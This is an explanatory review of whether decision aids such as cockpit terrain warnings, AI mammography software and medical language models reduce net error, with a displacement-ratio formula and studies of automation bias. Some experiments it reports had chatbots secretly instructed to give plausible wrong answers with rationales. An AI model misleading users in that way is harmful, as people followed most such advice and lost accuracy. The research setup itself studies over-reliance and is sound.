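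By a common estimate, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the device was introduced and about 2 a year soon afterwards. This comparison can't isolate the device's effect, because other safeguards arrived in the same period, including automatic alerts to air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low. But air traffic was growing, so the number of crashes would probably have risen without new safeguards.

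The device introduced new errors. Early versions gave many false alarms, so some crews came to doubt it. Near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978, a flight engineer switched off a correct warning, and the captain took the silence to mean he had slowed the descent enough. The aircraft hit the water and three passengers died. The alarm could also come too late, because the altimeter could not detect a mountain ahead. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, an American Airlines crew had about 12 seconds' warning. They tried to climb but left the speedbrakes out, and 159 people died.

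Engineers responded with an enhanced version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can give up to a minute's warning. Mistakes in the map could introduce new errors, but the longer warning removed the worst weakness of the original. Neither version could erode much of pilots' skill, because the device does not fly the aircraft and gives no warnings on most flights.

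### AI in breast screening

To counter noise, European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so that one may catch what the other misses. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly allocated the mammograms of 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

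In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but Hernström and colleagues told readers to finish their own reading before turning on the marks. Readers were also supposed to recall every woman in the riskiest 1 percent for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

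| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers than screening by two human readers (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 51 percent). The two groups had nearly the same number of false alarms, and radiologists did 44 percent less reading with AI support. The increase in cancers found is net of any that two human readers would have caught but AI-supported reading missed.

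The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that are found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and the result narrowly met that criterion. A news report, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presented the 12 percent reduction as established, which goes beyond the evidence.

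Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, larger and harder to treat, and screening is meant to find these early. Others might never have made the woman ill. Treating such a cancer harms her, but a count of false alarms doesn't include that harm because the biopsy confirms that the cancer is real.

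The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress. The next screening rounds should provide a better test, because if the software mostly found dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have fewer of them later.

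MASAI tested one software product on images from one make of machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. It did not test whether readers lose skill when they work with AI, a question researchers have since raised about colonoscopy. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that a tool can reduce total error. Gommers, quoted in AJMC (2026), said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

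### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for recognising problems that suit a technological fix. They contrasted childhood vaccination, where research has brought steady success, with the teaching of reading, where in their view it has not.

The first rule, as Hill quotes it in *Three rules for technological fixes*, is that the technology must "largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system. A reading method, by contrast, depends on the particular teacher and class using it.

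The second rule is that people must be able to assess the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that clear benefits let doctors, parents, schools and insurers coordinate, and help vaccines survive persistent opposition. Under the third rule, research is most likely to help when it improves an existing standardised technical core. Vaccine research has had such a core for more than two centuries. Sarewitz and Nelson saw no equivalent in the teaching of reading, and no compelling evidence that reading instruction had improved over a century. Supporters of phonics, which teaches children to link letters with sounds, would dispute that. But phonics depends on training teachers, which fits the rule about cause and effect.

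*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, shows that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a supporting theory or an established technical core. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising projects. They score each rule from 0 to 1, because a technology may meet it only in part, and reject any technology that scores zero on a rule. The rules concern only whether a fix will work, but Pielke observes in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that technologies that work invariably have downsides.

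Ground-proximity warnings fit the rules well. Crashes are easy to count, and engineers improved a standard device over decades. The warnings fit the cause-and-effect rule least well, because the alarm only prompts the pilot to climb. The pilot must still carry out the climb, and at Cali the crew tried and failed.

The mammogram and the routine for reading it give breast screening a standardised core. The software also addresses a direct cause of missed cancers, radiologists' failure to spot them, but preventing deaths depends on treatment as well. It is easy to count the cancers the software finds, but much harder to judge how many of them needed to be found. The rules therefore support the software more clearly as a way to detect cancer than as a way to save lives.

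Advice on open-ended judgement fits much less well. When a manager asks a language model whether to dismiss an employee, the result depends on what she mentions, how she reads the reply and what the company does next, so the model embodies little of the solution. People also disagree about what a good decision would be, and nobody can observe what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. It is harder to judge whether the model provides a standardised core. Millions of people may use the same model, and its developers can improve it for all of them at once. But the developers need to be able to tell better advice from worse, and a model may improve at answering exam questions without giving better advice about dismissals.

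Many tasks also mix the two kinds of judgement. An official who decides hardship claims has to add up a family's income, which anyone can check, and decide whether their circumstances are exceptional, which is a matter of opinion. The rules support using a tool for the sum and count against using one for the opinion. They don't clearly settle whether to use a language model that provides both in the same paragraph.

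## Counting the errors a tool removes and the errors it adds

Researchers can measure how much error a tool displaces when the right answer eventually becomes known, as with a suspected cancer or a claimant's income. The tool's advice prevents some mistakes people would have made and causes some they would have avoided.

Let *e* be the share of decisions that people get wrong without the tool. Let *c* be the share of those errors that they correct when they use it, and *s* the share of their correct decisions that they spoil. Their error rate with the tool is then

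e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The first term is the errors that remain and the second is the new ones. Dividing the errors the tool adds by the errors it removes gives the displacement ratio:

(1 − e)s / (e × c)

Suppose newly trained officials decide 1,000 claims and get 200 wrong. With a tool, they correct 100 of those errors but get 40 of the other 800 claims wrong. They now make 140 errors, 30 percent fewer than before, and the displacement ratio is 40/100, or 0.4. The strong thesis, that a fix only moves the problem, requires a ratio of 1 or more, while the weak thesis requires only a ratio above 0, which is probably true of nearly every tool.

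Many studies report only the net effect, as El Camino Hospital's figures on medication errors did. To find c and s separately, researchers can have each person judge a case alone and then again after seeing the advice. People who have already chosen an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it at the start, so these estimates apply best to tools that offer a second opinion.

### Why rare errors are hard to fix

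A tool that helps people who make many errors can harm people who make few. Suppose experienced officials get only 20 of the 1,000 claims wrong, and the tool again leads them to correct half. That removes 10 errors, but if they also change just over 1 percent of their 980 correct decisions to wrong ones, they add as many back. If they change 5 percent, as the new officials did, they add 49 errors and their error rate nearly triples, from 2 percent to 5.9 percent.

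A tool adds as many errors as it removes when s equals c × e / (1 − e). The table shows this value of s for a tool that leads people to correct half their errors.

| Unaided error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 decisions | Share of correct decisions people can spoil before the tool does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 21.4% |
| 20% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.1% |

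When people err 2 percent of the time, lowering s by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising c by 49 points. A designer working on rare errors should therefore worry more about bad advice than about missed errors. Ground-proximity warnings can work against a very rare error because they seldom sound, and so rarely disturb a crew that is flying safely.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a false alarm in the cockpit wastes some fuel, while a missed ridge can kill everyone aboard. We can allow for this by multiplying the displacement ratio by the average harm of an added error divided by the average harm of a removed one. The new officials' tool, with a ratio of 0.4, would do net harm if its added errors were on average more than two and a half times as harmful as the errors it removed. A warning device could have a ratio well above 1 and still be worth fitting. The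 weights are a matter of judgement, so people who agree on the counts may still disagree about how harmful each kind of error is.

### Forty-six physicians and a language model

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report the counts needed for the formula. They built a system called CORA, in which a language model searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

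Average accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across all 736 decisions, the results were:

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

These counts give e = 29.2 percent (215 of 736), c = 51.2 percent (110 of 215) and s = 4.4 percent (23 of 521). The displacement ratio was 23/110, or 0.21, so the physicians introduced about one new error for every five they removed. The new errors would have to be nearly five times as harmful as the old ones to cancel the gain. The harm from either kind could not be measured, because the questions came from test collections and involved no patients.

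If c and s stayed the same, CORA would add more errors than it removed for physicians whose unaided error rate was below about 8 percent. The real threshold is probably lower, since CORA would give bad advice less often on easier questions.

The study's figures also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Physicians who adopted its answer every time would have corrected 171 errors and introduced 48. Their displacement ratio would have been higher, at 0.28, but they would have made 92 errors instead of 128. A lower ratio therefore doesn't always mean fewer errors. The physicians in the study kept their ratio low partly by not adopting CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected their error.

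Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's advice, good or bad, when at least one cited passage seemed to support it. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 76.9 percent of cases with apparent support and 34 percent without it. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and 23 of 25 without it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

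The finding about bad advice is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the citations' support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The overall balance was not much worse where the citations looked good. In those cases, bad advice led the physicians to give up 15 correct answers and good advice led them to correct 93 wrong ones, or 0.16 errors added for each one removed. Where no citation seemed to support the answer, the numbers were 2 and 17, or 0.12 errors added for each one removed. CORA was right much more often when its citations looked supportive, which largely made up for the physicians' weaker resistance to bad advice.

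The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from physicians reconsidering their answers without CORA's help. The counts offer some evidence against this. All 110 corrections came in cases where CORA gave the right answer. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician switched to the right answer, though CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

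A bigger problem is that the researchers told physicians not to consult textbooks or other outside sources, which they could use at work, so some of the gain may come from having any reference at all. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers. GPT-5, with the same search system, answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly. A stronger model gives bad advice less often, but physicians might check its answers less carefully.

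### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

The physicians did better with CORA than alone, but worse than CORA would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern, on average, in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared 370 results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, so that tests with different scales can be analyzed together.

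People working with AI scored lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Malone called this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. But people with AI scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). The negative figure measures the loss from keeping a person involved when the AI would do better alone, or from adding AI when the person would do better alone, so it isn't evidence that AI makes people's decisions worse.

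One experiment in the analysis asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with AI, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. Per 100 reviews, people using the AI made 14 fewer errors than people working alone, but 4 more than the AI alone. In a similar task with pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

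These examples fit a wider pattern in which combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people were the better performers (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, but the analysis did not test how people made that choice. Combinations did worse than the better performer alone when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better when the task was to create something, such as a text or image (g = 0.19), though that gain could have been chance.

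The relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. If the law requires an official to decide, the comparison is between officials with and without the tool, and on average those with it do better. If an agency may let the software decide alone, it also needs to know whether adding an official improves the outcome. For tasks scored by accuracy, the displacement ratio is below 1 when people with the tool do better than people alone. However, results varied so much between experiments that a good average is weak evidence about a particular tool.

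The experiments mostly predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed experiments with generative AI and found much the same thing. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). AI agents did the review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain may be somewhat too high.

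Combinations of people and AI may do so badly against AI alone partly because most experiments are short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on whether people's answers were right. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

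Combinations of people and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone in experiments with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in those without (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may help people only if they can find out when it was misleading. The evidence is tentative, because only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment varied only the feedback.

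Feedback is also hardest to provide for some of the decisions people most want advice on, such as whether to dismiss an employee. Chanda's physicians received no feedback either. After a few months of seeing which of CORA's answers were correct, they might have used it better or grown careless.

Two older trials of GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, compared doctors using it with doctors who had only their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. This is a harder test than Chanda's, because the comparison group could look things up. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to the two groups and gave them up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Graders scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74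 percent without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8.

GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors apparently used little of what it could offer. Goh and colleagues nonetheless warned against letting it diagnose without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, adds that the confidence interval does not rule out a modest benefit. It also notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions.

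The second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on five cases about what to do for a patient. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that scores rose by 6.5 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) with the model's help, while each case took about two minutes longer. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, a newer randomised trial found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Again, doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The finding that GPT-4 gave no measurable help in diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to what current tools do.

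### Harms outside the count, and the case of safer cars

None of these studies counts all of a tool's harms and benefits. The two extra minutes per case might mean a longer wait for the next patient, who isn't in the trial. A doctor may lose skill over years of using a tool, which a one-hour experiment can't detect. Some errors leave no record, as when a wrongly refused claimant gives up without appealing. Benefits can go uncounted too, such as the extra patients a clinic can see because its doctors work faster.

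The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument that uncounted harms can cancel a safety gain completely. US regulators had required seat belts and other protective features in new cars from the 1960s, and in 1975 Peltzman argued that drivers responded by taking more risks, an effect now known as risk compensation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises his claim that more deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives that regulation saved inside them. In the terms used above, his claim implies a displacement ratio of about 1, but only if pedestrians are counted as well as drivers.

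*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) sets out the reasoning behind such claims. Drivers want both safety and speed. An airbag lowers the risk of injury at any given speed, so drivers give up less safety by going faster, and they may choose to do so. The theory does not predict how much faster they will drive, so they could keep all the extra safety, lose some or all of it, or end up less safe than before.

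Most of the later evidence suggests that riskier driving does not fully offset the benefit of safety devices. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the devices' direct benefit seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, were closer to Peltzman. They judged the offset large enough to matter but not to eliminate the benefit, though their estimates were imprecise.

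Deaths of people outside the car are a more direct test. Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) uses records of 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's argument predicts more. Robertson estimated some 37,000 fewer deaths.

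Research on seat-belt laws supports the same conclusion. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared US states and found that belt use lowered total traffic deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers took more risks. The reduction was much smaller than the US road-safety regulator had assumed, so a benefit can fall short of official forecasts even when drivers don't offset it. FORRT's catalogue of replications, under the same title, records that a 2023 reassessment confirmed the result and linked stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

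The best modern evidence for Peltzman's view comes from Winston and colleagues, who followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire cars with airbags and antilock brakes, which could make the devices look more effective than they are. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device significantly affected the chance of a collision or an injury. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. But they did not measure speed, and only 32 of the 646 accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from airbags.

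The studies therefore support some risk compensation in some settings, with a displacement ratio usually well below 1. Their figures can't be carried over to decision aids, because a driver feels a car's brakes at every stop, whereas a doctor may have little idea how often a tool protects her from a mistake. The more useful lesson is that the benefit and the risk can fall on different people. A driver who speeds up gets home earlier, while pedestrians bear part of the risk and gain nothing. A trial that counted only injuries to drivers would miss the harm to pedestrians.

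## Why people accept wrong advice from a tool

A decision aid adds errors mainly when people rely on it and make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. This can begin as a sensible response to a good tool. Suppose a program that checks prescriptions is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer independently. She spends 100 minutes on checks for every error she finds. With patients waiting, she starts to check less and gives the time to them. The program's next wrong answer looks like the earlier correct ones, so she accepts it.

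A more accurate program makes checking even less rewarding. If the program is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the pharmacist must spend more than 33 hours checking to find one error. Improving a tool therefore reduces the amount of bad advice but may increase the share of that advice people accept.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pharmacist dispenses a dose that the patient's chart rules out. The pharmacist may not check the chart, may explain the conflict away, or may read the chart without taking it in. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the captain near Pensacola took the alarm's silence to mean that his descent was safe. Omissions are harder to guard against because there is no output to question.

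### Experiments in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the flight instruments, and they did better. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the response rates of students with the computer were far below those of the other group.

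A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. From this comparison, it attributed the omission errors to the aid itself and not to a general tendency towards complacency. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails, and experimenters have to make it fail often enough to study. The 1999 result is good evidence that automation bias exists, but we can infer little from it about whether a real cockpit is safer without the computer.

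*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention. Operators become complacent, monitoring an automated system too little, when other tasks compete for their attention. If this explanation is right, an aid may be riskier on a busy ward than in a quiet laboratory, and a general warning to be careful will do little for someone who still has too much to watch.

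Two further experiments partly support this. In one, Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so the second person was not a reliable check.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, so users' own reports of whether they check a tool are unreliable.

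### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Doctors with years of training make the same errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones. A later simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more advanced training protected readers, though it had only 20 participants.

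An eye-tracking study covered in the same review measured omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71 percent without prompts and 39 percent with them. The study had few readers and the researchers had included many AI errors in the set, but the result is consistent with the students' omissions in the simulator.

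Language models can mislead even doctors who have learned about the risk. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the researchers could not tell because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

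People may respond this way to any adviser who seems competent. In an experiment cited in the review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This is compatible with the simulator findings, because those studies compared an aid with no aid, not with a human adviser. A machine does change how often people receive advice and how many of them receive the same advice.

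Doctors seem to follow wrong advice less often in ordinary care than in Dratsch's experiment, but still often enough to affect treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

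### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

The largest recent experiments, reported in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested members of the public on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short rationale.

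People who could use the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

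Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over one task, such as a sum, and keeps reasoning. The results show that people followed wrong answers, but are weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking. Some people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, so the follow rate of about 80 percent overstates the chatbot's influence. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

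The same figures also show how often a chatbot can be wrong before people are worse off using it. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent, which equals the unaided 45.8 percent when p is about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong more than half the time could have left these people slightly better off on average, because the puzzles were hard for them. The balance would be much less favourable for experts who rarely err.

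A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72.3 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 74.6 percent for people with unlimited time, whereas the attention account might predict that the time limit would make people follow more of it. A deadline isn't the same as a competing task, though, and asking a chatbot may be quicker than solving a puzzle but no quicker than guessing.

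Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model they used almost always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a later experiment, among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent. People declined just as rarely when the advice appeared without their asking for it, as it does in many search engines.

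Marcoccia and colleagues designed these questions to make the AI fail, so the results do not measure the harm from ordinary use. Participants had no reason to expect failure, and some stronger models answered many of the same questions correctly. Still, when clerks or junior doctors realize they don't know something, they often ask a supervisor or call a senior doctor. If people stopped asking for help in this way, a count of right and wrong answers would not show it.

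### Why wrong advice did little harm in lung pathology

A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology seems at first to contradict this. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases from tissue slides. Each pathologist read every case twice, once with the model's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings. With the model, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent, and all eight pathologists improved. 477 wrong diagnoses became right and 32 right ones became wrong, a displacement ratio (new errors divided by corrected errors) of 0.07.

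Pathologists often accepted the model's wrong advice, but it rarely did harm. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched it in 93 of them, or 77.5 percent, which is close to the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so only 12 went from right to wrong.

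The match rate overstates the model's influence. Two of the four diagnostic tasks offered only two answers, such as benign or malignant, so anyone who erred on a case that the model got wrong necessarily gave the same answer as the model. A fairer measure is how often pathologists gave up a right answer. They started with a right answer in at most 39 of the 120 readings and gave it up in 12, or at least 31 percent. The physicians who used the dermatology system CORA gave up 17 of 48 right answers, or 35 percent, when its advice was wrong, so the pathologists were probably no better than they were at resisting bad advice. Some of the 12 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists changed at least 19 other diagnoses from right to wrong even though the model was right.

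The studies differed in how often the advice was wrong and on which cases. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, and the pathology model's predictions were wrong in 2.3 percent. Experimenters who plant errors can put them on cases that people would have judged correctly. The pathology model's errors were not planted, and most were on cases that the pathologists also got wrong alone, so the model had few chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This protection depends on the tool and its users making errors on the same cases. A model that failed on cases pathologists find easy, perhaps because a laboratory had changed its staining method, could do much more harm at the same error rate.

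The pathologists also rejected correct advice, and this caused more errors than accepting wrong advice did. They made more than 400 wrong diagnoses with the model's help, and in over 300 of those the model's diagnosis was correct.

### Remedies

A remedy should make people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. In the pathology trial, a warning that prevented all 12 changes from right to wrong would have had no net benefit if it had also prevented 12 of the 477 corrections (2.5 percent). Making people generally distrust an accurate tool is therefore a poor remedy. Studies that report only how people respond to wrong advice cannot show whether a remedy also makes them reject more right advice.

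Explanations do not always stop people from accepting a tool's wrong advice, though designers often hope they will expose its mistakes. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. According to Bokov and colleagues, the biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. They also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. Citations that seemed to support CORA's answers also raised acceptance of both good and bad advice.

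Reasons may add little to advice that is already persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that a chatbot swayed people's judgements about moral dilemmas whether or not it gave reasons. Such dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the study shows that the advice influenced people but not that it led them into error.

An explanation is more likely to help when checking it is easier than solving the problem. A radiologist can inspect a spot marked on a mammogram, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that this difference explains why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

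A person who writes down an answer before seeing the tool's has something to compare with it. This is also one of the few remedies that could reduce omissions, because the person must search the whole image before learning what the tool flagged. Readers in the Swedish breast-screening trial were asked to do roughly this, although they could see the risk score from the start.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice may also make people stubborn. The CORA physicians all answered alone first, and they often kept their answers against good advice as well as bad. The study doesn't show whether committing first caused this, because nobody in it saw the advice before answering.

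The randomised trial by Everett and co-authors (2026) tested asking for the doctor's opinion before and after showing the AI's. Doctors benefited from the AI either way, which suggests that a hospital can ask for the doctor's opinion first and still gain from the tool. But the result does not establish that either order makes doctors better at telling good advice from bad, because doctors could accept less bad advice in one order, reject more good advice, and still get a similar overall score.

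A tool could mark its lowest-confidence answers so that people know which ones to check. This would direct their attention to errors, but only if low confidence coincides with error. Suppose a display had marked 300 of the 5,264 pathology readings as doubtful, including 90 of the 120 wrong predictions. A pathologist could then check 300 readings closely instead of all 5,264, but she would still need a way to tell the 90 wrong predictions from the 210 right ones. Guo and colleagues recommend testing such displays, along with marks that show where on the slide to look.

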